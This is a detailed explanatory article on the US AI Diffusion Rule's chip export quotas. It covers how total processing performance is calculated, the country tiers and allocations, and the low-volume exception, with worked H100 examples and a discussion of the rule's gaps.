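# Country and company compute quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule, measured in total processing performance

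## What total processing performance is and how the rule added it up

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation that limited how much AI computing power companies could ship to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. Earlier chip controls mostly restricted which chips could go to which countries, while this rule also set quotas on the amount of computing power for most countries and for certain companies.

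BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP) rather than in chips or dollars. TPP rates a chip's peak arithmetic speed, weighted by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Most countries each had 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, with separate amounts for small orders and for approved data centre companies.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Approved data centre companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. As an interim final rule, it had legal force while the agency was still taking comments. According to the preamble, exports counted against the quotas from the effective date, but *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a web page for exporters from the Bureau of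 Industry and Security (BIS), gives 1 January 2025 as the start date. The discrepancy made little difference because BIS called off enforcement in May 2025 and formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

### The rating of one chip

The definition of TPP sits in the technical notes to classification 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US list of controlled goods:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

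If a chip has several processing units, the manufacturer works this out for each and adds up the results.

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip does this by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The notes define this step, called a multiply-accumulate, as D = A × B + C. MacTOPS is the number of these steps, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chip makers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed the manufacturer advertises.

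TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations because chips can trade precision for speed. A number in an 8-bit format takes up half the space of a 16-bit one, and many AI chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The multiplication gives these chips the same TPP at either bit length. In the notes' example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

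The notes also specify which figures to use. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. The relevant bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps its running total in 32 bits is rated as a 16-bit chip. The speed must be the one for dense matrices. Some AI chips have a "sparse" mode that saves time by skipping zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting faster speed, but it doesn't count toward TPP.

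Take the H100, the Nvidia data centre chip that went on sale in 2022 and became the usual yardstick for AI computing. For the version that goes into large servers, Nvidia's specifications give about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, both for dense matrices. The rating is therefore:

- at 16 bits, 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits, 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

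The two numbers differ by 8 only because the published speeds are rounded. The difference also appears in other people's chip counts below.

### From a threshold to a total

BIS was already using TPP to control AI chips before it set the quotas. Its controls on these chips began in October 2022. A year later, after complaints about how complicated the first version was, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the original test in 3A090 with a simpler one, effective from 17 November 2023. Under that test, which the 2025 rule kept, a chip falls into the top category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuitry. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 would meet the density condition if that area were about 270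 square millimetres or less, so the second criterion covers chips whose total performance is modest but high for their size.

The 2023 test looked at one chip at a time, and each chip either met the threshold or didn't. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the H100 at almost ten times the TPP threshold. That is right for the 1,600 threshold, while the H100 is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The margin made no difference to the result, so a chip rated at 5,000 landed in the same category as one rated at 50,000.

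TPP had only needed to be good enough to sort chips into categories. Once BIS used it to measure quotas, the size of the difference between two chips' ratings mattered a great deal. A chip with twice the TPP uses up twice as much of a quota, so the buyer gets half as many.

BIS introduced quotas because what it was trying to prevent had changed. The earlier controls rested on a judgement that military and intelligence services in countries such as China could use even a small number of advanced chips, for instance in weapons design or mass surveillance, so a quota would have served no purpose. By 2025 BIS was also worried about the training of the most capable AI models, which takes thousands of chips working together for months. On this view, a few hundred chips in a hospital or a university are no threat, but a very large cluster might be. So BIS decided that it had to "restrict the export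 of quantities of advanced ICs sufficient to train such models" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). It meant the quotas to let buyers in the affected countries develop any model short of the most advanced.

A second motive for the caps was to curb smuggling. BIS pointed to press and other public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the caps were an admission that the US could not police every buyer, and would instead leave less surplus computing power that might reach China. BIS also wanted the default quotas to be tight enough that companies would accept security inspections and reporting in return for larger ones.

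The case for counting chips treats chips as a proxy for the computation that goes into training, and that computation as a proxy for what the finished model can do. BIS acknowledged the second approximation, calling training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promising to consider better measures if they appeared. It cited "empirical evidence compiled by leading AI researchers" but did not name the researchers or the studies. BIS wrote much less in the preamble about the first approximation, that a sum of peak ratings is a good measure of what a group of chips can do, even though every quota depends on it.

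### Adding up an order

Exporters had to calculate the aggregate TPP of each item in an order "by adding the TPP for each integrated circuit" and enter the total on the licence application. They also had to attach a purchase order or similar contract, so that nobody could reserve a country's quota for chips that no customer had agreed to buy. An exporter selling to several countries with quotas had to file a separate application, with its own total, for each country.

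A server with eight H100s has 8 × 15,824 = 126,592 TPP. A thousand such servers have about 127 million TPP, or 16 percent of one country's three-year quota. The rule does not adjust for the chips' memory or the quality of the network between them, so a thousand servers in one building have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand scattered over fifty sites.

Only chips at or above the 3A090.a thresholds counted, along with the circuit boards and computers that contained them. Chips in a lower category, 3A090.b, still needed a licence for some destinations but did not use any quota. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip, as an example of one that did not count against the cap. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 therefore used 4,800 units of quota, while chips just below that figure used none, however many a country bought,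 if their performance density was also low enough.

Some chips above the line escaped the count as well:

- Chips on their way to a private company for manufacturing work or storage, before sale to the final customer, did not count towards the country quotas.
- Chips that a country had received before 2025 did not count either.
- Graphics cards for gaming and similar products can have a TPP above 4,800. If the maker had not designed or marketed them for data centres, an existing exception let exporters ship them without a licence, and the 2025 rule extended that exception to every country not under a US arms embargo, apart from Macau. Since BIS measured a country's use of its quota by adding up the licences it had granted, these cards would not have shown up in the total.

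### Three groups of countries

Before 2025, exporters of 3A090.a chips needed a licence only for countries under a US arms embargo and some others, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world. It also covered most advanced chips made abroad, because BIS claims authority over those made with US technology or software. Shipping an H100 directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Brazil would have required US permission.

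BIS then eased much of this restriction through exceptions and favourable licensing policies, depending on which of three groups the buyer belonged to. Commentators usually call these groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

| Group | Members | Treatment of 3A090.a chips |
|---|---|---|
| Listed allies | Twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) and six elsewhere (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) | No country quota, and generally no need to apply for a licence |
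| Capped countries | All countries in neither of the other groups | BIS would normally approve licences up to the country's quota and refuse them after that |
| Arms-embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 in the export regulations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; BIS treated Macau the same way | BIS would normally refuse |

BIS said it chose the 18 allies because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking and their industries were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. A buyer in an allied country such as Germany or Japan had to sign a certification promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without permission. The White House therefore slightly overstated the exemption when it told the public that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to the 18.

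The capped group was very mixed. CSIS noted that it put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen, and that it included Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal even though they are NATO members. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists Cyprus in the embargoed group even though Cyprus belongs to the European Union.

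BIS assigned a buyer to a group based on its location and on where it and any ultimate parent company had their headquarters. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counted as Chinese, and BIS would normally refuse it a licence. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the exception for allies.

### The H100 behind the quotas

In public, officials described the limits as numbers of chips. The White House gave them as roughly 1,700 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) for small orders, 50,000 for a country and 320,000 for an approved company. It did not say which GPU it meant, but dividing the rule's limits on total processing performance by these counts identifies it.

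The quotas for approved companies start at 633,000,000 TPP and rise in steps to 5,064,000,000. Divide the first by 40,000 and the last by 320,000, and both give exactly 15,825. All the steps in between are also 15,825 times a multiple of 10,000. Since an H100 at 16 bits comes to 15,824, there is not much doubt about what happened: BIS chose round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. It is not clear where the extra 1 came from, as BIS did not publish the conversion. (Nvidia's later H200 would fit equally well, since it is essentially an H100 with more memory.)

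The other limits follow the same pattern, with some rounding afterwards.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | Number of chips | Chips × 15,825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved company, start of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 633,000,000 |
| Approved company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 5,064,000,000 |
| Capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 791,250,000 |
| Small orders, one buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 26,902,500 |

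The White House gave the last three chip counts itself. The 40,000 is an inference from the division.

CSIS gives slightly lower quotas of 49,901 H100-equivalents for a capped country, rather than 50,000, and 319,874 for an approved company, rather than 320,000. An H100-equivalent is an amount of TPP divided by the rating of one H100. The CSIS figures imply a rating of about 15,831, which is the H100's 8-bit rating before it is rounded to 15,832. This choice of divisor explains the whole difference for the approved company, but only about 20 of the 99 chips for the country. The other 79 come from BIS rounding the country quota down from 791.25 million TPP to 790 million, which gives 49,921 H100-equivalents when divided by BIS's own H100 rating.

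The legal limit for a country was 790 million TPP. Describing it as 50,000 chips is close enough for practical purposes if the chips are H100s, since the discrepancy is only 0.2 percent, but the same quota would have covered fewer chips of a faster model.

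## The 790 million TPP allocation for each country

Exporters generally had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence to send top-category AI chips to a capped country. BIS would review applications under a "presumption of approval", meaning it would need a reason to refuse them, until the total computing power it had licensed to that country reached 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. After that, it would review applications under a "policy of denial".

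Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, interprets the second phrase to mean that BIS would deny the application outright. That is formally stricter than the "presumption of denial" BIS applied to China, though the practical difference may have been small.

BIS did not divide a country's quota among buyers or years, so one company could have used all of it with a single order for about 50,000 H100s. CSIS points out that a country that used up its quota in 2025 or 2026 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. BIS promised to review later allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it set no figure for 2028 that exporters could use for planning.

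### From an order to the running total

The count started with the TPP total and the purchase order in the licence application. The purchase order could be conditional on the licence, so a buyer didn't have to commit money to chips that BIS might not license. But it had to state real quantities, because BIS would generally license no more than the amount ordered.

These licences normally lasted one year, while most US export licences last four. An exporter could ask for a longer term in the application or request an extension later. Short licences suit a quota because a four-year licence for chips that never shipped would have tied up part of a country's allocation past the end of 2027. But BIS did not say whether the TPP on an expired, unused licence would go back to the country.

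The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to keep the totals public, and its web page for exporters has a "Country Allocation Dashboard" meant to show each country's allocation next to the TPP licensed so far. BIS lists the last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS called off enforcement on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, so there is no real record of how fast any country would have used up its quota.

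### Licences, shipments or installed chips

BIS described the count in several inconsistent ways, and the biggest discrepancy is over the period covered. In the preamble, BIS planned to add up the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year", but in the regulation it would do so "cumulatively beginning in 2025". If the total reset every January, a country could have received 790 million TPP in each of three years, for a total of 2.37 billion TPP, or about 150,000 H100s instead of 50,000.

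The cumulative version is almost certainly right, because the regulation is the binding text and the preamble only explains it. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS also describes the 790 million as the allocation for "the entire period to and inclusive of 2027". The calendar-year phrase may be left over from an earlier draft.

BIS counted licences from 2025 onward against the quota and left out everything delivered earlier. A country that already had 300 million TPP could therefore have bought its full 790 million and ended up with 1.09 billion. BIS called the quota a "permitted cumulative installed base", but an installed base is the stock of chips in place at a given time, and enforcing a limit on that would require an inventory of every relevant chip in the country, including old ones. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, called the limit a "purchase cap", which is closer to how it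 would have worked.

Under the preamble, the quota still resembled a limit on installed chips in one way, because chips that dropped out through "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" would stop counting. A country could therefore replace worn-out chips without using up more quota. But BIS wrote this into the regulation only for approved data centre companies, not for countries. Those companies also had to report their lost and discarded chips twice a year. The country licensing paragraphs did not require this of ordinary buyers, so it is unclear how BIS would have known what to subtract.

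The subtraction mattered most for resale. The licence requirement covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so if a Brazilian company sold 1,000 used H100s to another Brazilian company, the sale could need its own licence. BIS would then have to subtract the first owner's chips from the total to avoid counting them twice. Read literally, the inclusion of "loss" means that chips that vanished from a warehouse, perhaps on their way to China, would have freed up quota for replacements, even though BIS intended the limit partly to reduce smuggling.

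The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), gives another version, in which the presumption of approval lasts until the chips "exported or reexported" to a country exceed its allocation. Since an exporter could have a year to ship after getting a licence, a total based on shipments could be well below one based on licences.

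Whether BIS counted licences or shipments would have mattered most in the first few months. BIS wrote that exports counted from January 2025, but exporters to countries such as Malaysia did not need a licence until 15 May. If BIS counted only licences, as the regulation provides, nothing Malaysian companies bought in those four months would have counted toward the quota. To count shipments instead, BIS would have needed a way to find out about them without licences.

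It is also unclear how the quota applied to an American company that built a data centre in India, for example, without first getting approved status. BIS said on its web page that chips licensed to a company without that status would count against the host country's allocation. But one paragraph of the regulation gives a presumption of approval to any buyer headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, and the next applies the quota to any shipment to a capped country. The American company would have fallen under both paragraphs, so on one reading its chips would have counted against India's quota, but BIS would still have presumed approval after the quota ran out.

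### A ledger with four orders

Small orders under the low-volume exception did not count towards a country's allocation, and neither did chips for approved data centre companies, whether those companies were based in the host country or abroad. Chips in manufacturing or storage were also exempt, provided the exporter kept records of what entered and left each facility and updated them at least every six months.

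Suppose a capped country receives four orders of H100s, which are rated at 15,824 TPP each. The third buyer is a national validated end user, a data centre owner with BIS approval to build in one named country.

| Order | Route | TPP of the order | Country's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, 20,000 chips | Licence | 316,480,000 | 316,480,000 |
| University, 1,000 chips | Low-volume exception | 15,824,000 | 316,480,000 |
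| National validated end user, 30,000 chips | Company's own quota | 474,720,000 | 316,480,000 |
| Telecoms company, 25,000 chips | Licence | 395,600,000 | 712,080,000 |

The country has now bought 76,000 chips totaling about 1.2 billion TPP, roughly one and a half times its allocation. But its official total is still 77.92 million TPP below the limit, enough for 4,924 more H100s.

If a fifth buyer then applies for 10,000 chips, the regulation doesn't make clear how BIS should respond. The policy of denial doesn't apply because the country hasn't yet reached its allocation, but the order would take the country past the limit. BIS might license the first 4,924 chips and refuse the rest, or ask the exporter to submit a smaller order. If 2,000 of the telecoms company's chips had failed in the meantime, and BIS followed the preamble and subtracted them, there would be room for 6,924.

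The cloud company might later become a national validated end user itself. BIS discussed this case on its web page, using an imaginary "company ABC". Before approval, the company's licensed chips count against the host country's allocation. After approval, the company has its own quota, and chips under that quota do not count against the country's allocation. BIS did not say what happens to the chips the company already owns. The company quotas covered chips already installed, so if those 316 million TPP also stayed on the country's total, the same chips would use up two quotas. If BIS removed them, the country would get back 40 percent of its allocation.

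### Up to double for governments that gave assurances

A country's government could get the quota raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP, which Perkins Coie estimates is roughly 100,000 high-end chips. In the example above, doubling the quota would increase the remaining room from 4,924 H100s to about 54,800.

In return, the government had to assure the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. BIS did not publish a list of measures that would be sufficient. It could also grant less than the full doubling, and it did not explain how it would decide the amount.

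The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations, but a company could prompt the talks. BIS told exporters who wanted to exceed a country's quota to say so in the licence application and to give contact details for the foreign officials BIS should talk to about assurances. Once the two governments had agreed, BIS would add the country to a published list, which had no countries on it when the rule came out.

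### The same number for every country

All capped countries had equal allocations, regardless of their population or number of data centres. BIS called these "uniform default country allocations" and fixed the number for three years to make the rule predictable. But BIS did not explain in the preamble why it chose 790 million or why every capped country should have the same number.

One security argument for a uniform quota is that a cluster of 50,000 chips can train the same models however many people live around it, so if BIS was worried about large clusters, Switzerland's population was irrelevant. But the quota applied to each country's total rather than to individual clusters. In a small country, one company might have been able to put the whole quota into one building. In a large country, hospitals, universities, banks and start-ups would all have had to share the same amount, even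 if none of them wanted a large cluster.

India, with about 1.45 billion people, would have had the same quota as Switzerland, with about 9 million. That is one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 180 Swiss. A region divided into more countries would also have had a larger total quota. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, with about 6 million people in total, could have received three times as much as India.

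Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies. Of the other 17, 16 had the standard quota if Cyprus counts as embargoed. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their exclusion bitterly, given their support for US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For the Baltic states, at least, the main problem was probably status rather than a shortage of chips, since 50,000 H100s is a lot for a country the size of Estonia. The exclusion also divided the EU's single market, since a German company could not freely transfer its chips to a Polish one.

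CSIS inferred that Washington had looked not only for friendly countries but also, unofficially, for ones whose export enforcement closely matched its own. It suggested that officials thought chips might leak to China from parts of Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, and that Switzerland's neutrality and India's history of non-alignment counted against them. These guesses are plausible, but BIS gave only general criteria and did not explain its decision on any particular country.

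The quota looks much smaller when compared with the data centres that some capped countries were planning. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, named Malaysia as the country the rule would hit hardest. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and nearly half of the 2027 capacity would be suited to the latest Nvidia AI chips. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers for a full country quota of H100s would need about 64 megawatts. Malaysia's ordinary quota would therefore have used, by this rough calculation, less than 4 percent of the capacity suited to such chips.

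CSIS gives other examples:

- **India** had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity. The chairman of Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani, had also announced a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat, at a projected cost of $20 billion to $30 billion. CSIS puts the price of a whole country's quota of H100s at roughly $1.25 billion.
- **Brazil** had a proposal from Scala Data Centers for an "AI City" of 4.75 gigawatts, at a cost of more than $90 billion.
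- **The United Arab Emirates** had 406 megawatts of planned capacity from the company G42/Khazna, which was considering about 5 gigawatts across the Middle East in the longer run.
- **Singapore** had less to lose than its neighbours. It was already short of electricity and had paused new data centres in 2019. In 2024 it pledged to add only 300 megawatts.

Some of these announced projects might never have gone ahead. CSIS notes that most of the Gulf's largest projects had not started groundwork. But even a tenth of the capacity planned for Malaysia and India could have held several times the quota in H100s.

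The 790 million TPP allocation, with its presumption of approval, was an improvement for buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. They had already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and BIS had not stated an amount it would normally approve. CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome the clarity. In Malaysia, by contrast, the allocation was a new restriction.

Defenders of the rule argued that it would affect few countries in practice. According to the SemiAnalysis figures, the United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and together with the 18 listed allies it had more than three quarters. Nine of those allies had more than a gigawatt of planned AI capacity, compared with only four capped countries. CSIS answered that countries with little chance of leading in AI would still resent being barred from competing. It expected this resentment to push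 countries towards open AI models, many of them Chinese, or towards building more modest AI technology of their own.

The other reply was that anyone planning a large data centre could use a separate route. Approved companies had their own quotas, and BIS did not limit how many of them could operate in one country, so the 790 million TPP allocation did not cap a country's total computing power. This answers much of the complaint about Malaysia's gigawatts of data centres, provided companies could get approval.

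CSIS doubted that local companies could get approval quickly. An applicant had to undergo a review by four government departments and show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, which was expensive for companies that had chosen Chinese equipment for its low price. American cloud companies already routinely met many of the security requirements. Developers with loans to repay and empty server racks could not afford a long wait, so CSIS expected many to lease their buildings to American or allied companies instead. India had some protection because much of its planned capacity was already tied to American cloud companies. Malaysia was more exposed, partly because of its Chinese customers. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

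The uniform quota would therefore probably have affected who owned the chips in these countries more than how many chips there were. It also meant that BIS could treat Malaysia as a greater smuggling risk than Switzerland only by refusing individual licences. When BIS removed the quotas in November 2026, it instead cited diversion risks and added licence requirements for five named countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

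## The exception for small orders

Under the low-volume exception, one buyer in a capped country could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count towards the country allocation, so a university or hospital that wanted only a few hundred did not have to compete for part of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered amounts within this limit "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

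The exception's formal name is License Exception Low Processing Performance, but it covered the same powerful chips as the rest of the rule and limited only how many a buyer could have. It excluded only arms-embargoed countries, Macau, and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. An Indian company with a data centre in Germany could use this exception, but not the one for listed allies.

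The figure of 1,700 is slightly too high. At 15,824 TPP each, 1,700 H100s come to 26,900,800 TPP, which is 800 over the limit. A buyer could have bought at most 1,699 chips, or 212 servers with the usual eight chips each.

### Who counted as one buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the section of the regulations that contains the exception, identifies the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips. A group with twenty subsidiaries in twenty countries therefore had one limit for all of them. The preamble identifies the buyer only as the entity that owns the chips, and a notice to exporters gives the limit "per end user", but the regulation is the binding version. Without its reference to the parent, a company could have multiplied its limit by setting up subsidiaries.

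Unlike other owners, those based in listed allies could count chips against the operator's limit instead of their own if another organisation was going to operate them. An American leasing company could thus have placed up to 1,700 H100s a year with each of several operators, such as a hospital group in Kenya and a bank in Chile.

BIS excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country from the exception. A Peruvian reseller could not import servers under the exception and sell them to local universities, because each sale would have been a transfer within Peru. The seller had to export directly to the final owner, although the goods could pass through intermediaries on the way. This made smuggling harder but inconvenienced the small buyers BIS wanted to help, since they often buy hardware from a local reseller.

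The rule also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Another section of the export regulations lists the only exceptions that exporters could use for these chips in countries where a licence was already required before 2025. BIS added the rule's other two new exceptions to that list but left out the small-order exception, so on a literal reading it did not apply in those countries. BIS probably didn't intend this. Its notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), gives the exception a customs code, which exporters could use for every country except Macau and those under an arms embargo.

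The omission would have mattered most at the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the new exceptions available as soon as it published the rule, for companies that could move quickly. But exporters to most capped countries did not need a licence until 15 May 2025. Until then, the exception could have spared exporters a licence application only for shipments to the countries that BIS had apparently left out by accident.

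### Certificates and notices

BIS relied on a certificate from the buyer and a few emailed notices instead of reviewing orders under the exception in advance. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the requirement for buyers in listed allied countries.

| Trigger | What BIS received | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any shipment under the low-volume exception | A copy of the buyer's certificate, from the exporter | Within 30 days after shipment |
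| A shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s) | A notice from the exporter | Before shipment |
| The buyer reaches 26,900,000 TPP in a year | A notice from the buyer | As soon as the last shipment arrives |
| A buyer in a listed ally receives a total of 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s) | A copy of the buyer's certificate, from the exporter | Before the first shipment |

In the certificate, the buyer promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses and confirmed that it had not already received 26,900,000 TPP that year under the exception. According to the preamble, the buyer also had to confirm that the new order would not take it over the limit, but BIS left this out of the regulatory text. A buyer that had already received 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign the certificate for another 1,600. The shipment would still have broken the annual limit, but the exporter could not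 have known that from the certificate.

BIS set no minimum period for the advance notice, so an exporter could have sent the email and shipped the chips on the same day. A separate exception, for weaker chips and gaming cards bound for arms-embargoed countries, requires exporters to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead so that officials can examine the sale. The trigger also applied to each shipment rather than to the whole order. Twenty-five servers with eight H100s each come to 3,164,800 TPP, just under the trigger, so an exporter could have delivered a buyer's whole annual limit in nine shipments without giving advance notice.

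The buyer's own notice was due when the buyer had received "the maximum allowable 26,900,000 TPP", but each chip model has a fixed TPP, so few orders would add up to exactly that. A buyer with 212 H100 servers would have had 62,496 TPP left, too little for another server. It would in effect have reached its limit, but arguably would not have had to tell BIS.

Buyers in listed allies also had to sign a certificate, but only once, and the exporter had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253,000,000 TPP. A German company could have bought 15,000 H100s without BIS seeing its certificate, while BIS would have received one for a single server sold to a university in Peru.

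BIS did not specify the period over which shipments count toward the 253 million TPP threshold. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's guide, applies the figure to a single shipment in one passage and to large orders in another. The regulation refers to a cumulative total but also requires the exporter to file before the first shipment. An exporter whose customer started with small orders and reached 16,000 chips after two years could hardly have known at the start that it had to file.

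### A mixed order and three years of purchases

Suppose a research institute in a capped country orders four kinds of Nvidia chip in one year. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to BIS in 2025. The comment gives 16-bit speeds of 312 trillion operations a second for the older A100 and 2,500 trillion for each of the two GPUs in the newer GB200. Multiplying these speeds, in trillions, by 16 gives the TPP.

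| Chip | Number | TPP of each | TPP counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 800 | 4,992 | 3,993,600 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 15,824 | 15,824,000 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 144 | 40,000 | 5,760,000 |
| H20 | 500 | Below the 3A090.a thresholds | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,444** | | **25,577,600** |

The institute is 1,322,400 TPP below its limit, which leaves room for 83 more H100s. The A100s count because their rating is just above 4,800. If the exporter ships each model separately, it has to notify BIS before sending the A100s, H100s and GB200s.

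On 1 January the institute's total resets to zero. The institute can't carry over its unused 1.3 million TPP, but it can receive up to another 26.9 million during the new year. A buyer that used the full amount in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s, roughly a tenth of a country's allocation for those three years. It could also have taken one year's chips in December and the next year's in January, receiving about 3,400 H100s within a few weeks.

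### Many small buyers

BIS limited how much each buyer could receive under the exception, but not how many buyers in a country could use it. Ten buyers using their full limits for three years would have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country allocation, without using any of that allocation. Thirty buyers could have received the same amount in one year.

The exception made the uniform allocation less harsh on large countries. India has far more companies and universities that could spend tens of millions of dollars on chips than Estonia does, so it could have imported far more this way. This was defensible on BIS's reasoning, since the chips of thirty unrelated owners with 1,700 each do not form one large cluster.

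Buyers under the low-volume exception could have combined their chips, because the exception did not require them to keep the chips in different buildings or use them for separate purposes. Buyers in listed allied countries had to promise not to rent their chips to outside companies for training models with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, the level at which BIS also controlled the models. BIS did not ask for that promise under the low-volume exception, so several buyers could have rented their chips to the same AI developer, provided it was not a prohibited user.

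Smugglers could have exploited the same gap with shell companies. Counting subsidiaries' purchases toward their ultimate parent's total would have stopped a company from using its own subsidiaries this way, but it wouldn't have caught shells with different owners on paper. BIS would eventually have received a certificate from each shell. It could then have barred suspicious buyers from the exception by adding them to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the first shipments might already have left for China.

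### The dispute over the threshold

In a submission to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to lower the threshold. It repeated the request almost word for word in its comment to BIS on 29 April. It valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and argued that allowing orders of that size without review created a smuggling risk. Anthropic accepted that the exception served legitimate commercial purposes. It did not propose a new threshold, but wanted the four government agencies on the End-User Review Committee to work out the right balance.

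The next day, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described the loophole more concretely, warning that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit". This is not quite right, because the limit covered everything one buyer received in a year. The same owner would have needed a licence for a second purchase of 1,600 H100s. The risk came from purchases by different buyers, or by shell companies that looked like different buyers.

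Anthropic's examples of smuggling give mixed support for a lower threshold. In one, prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At $40 million per buyer, the scheme would have needed about ten apparently unrelated buyers in one year, so the existing limit would have been an obstacle. In another, smugglers sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 per chip, compared with more than $23,000 for an H100, so these were not the kind of chips the exception covered. South Korea was also a listed ally.

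Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule as a whole, though that doesn't make its point about smuggling wrong. It wrote in the same comment that a chip shortage was constraining American AI labs, and fewer sales abroad might have left more chips for companies like itself.

The White House had defended the exception when it announced the rule, saying that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with clearly harmless purposes. It published no figures, but the claim is easy to believe because few universities buy $40 million worth of AI chips in a year. Requiring a licence for all of these orders would have left officials with less time for the large ones.

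The White House also called the exception an improvement over the status quo, but that was true only where buyers had already needed licences. A university in Brazil, which had not needed one, faced new paperwork. The exception's main advantage over a licence was a shorter wait. It did not save work by BIS's general estimates, which were 1.5 hours for a licence-exception submission and about half an hour for a filing in its licensing system.

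According to InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, a source said Trump administration officials were considering lowering the cutoff to 500 H100s, or about 7.9 million TPP. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that former officials suggested either a similar change or requiring sellers to check their customers more carefully.

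If the cutoff had remained an annual limit per buyer, a smuggler would have needed 34 shell companies instead of ten to bring in as much as a country's allocation over three years. That would have been more trouble and easier to notice, but the total would still have had no ceiling. Meanwhile, a university that wanted 1,000 H100s would have needed a licence, and its order would have used 2 percent of its country's allocation. Better checks on customers would have addressed shell companies more directly, without taking the exception away from genuine buyers.

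## Quotas for approved data centre companies

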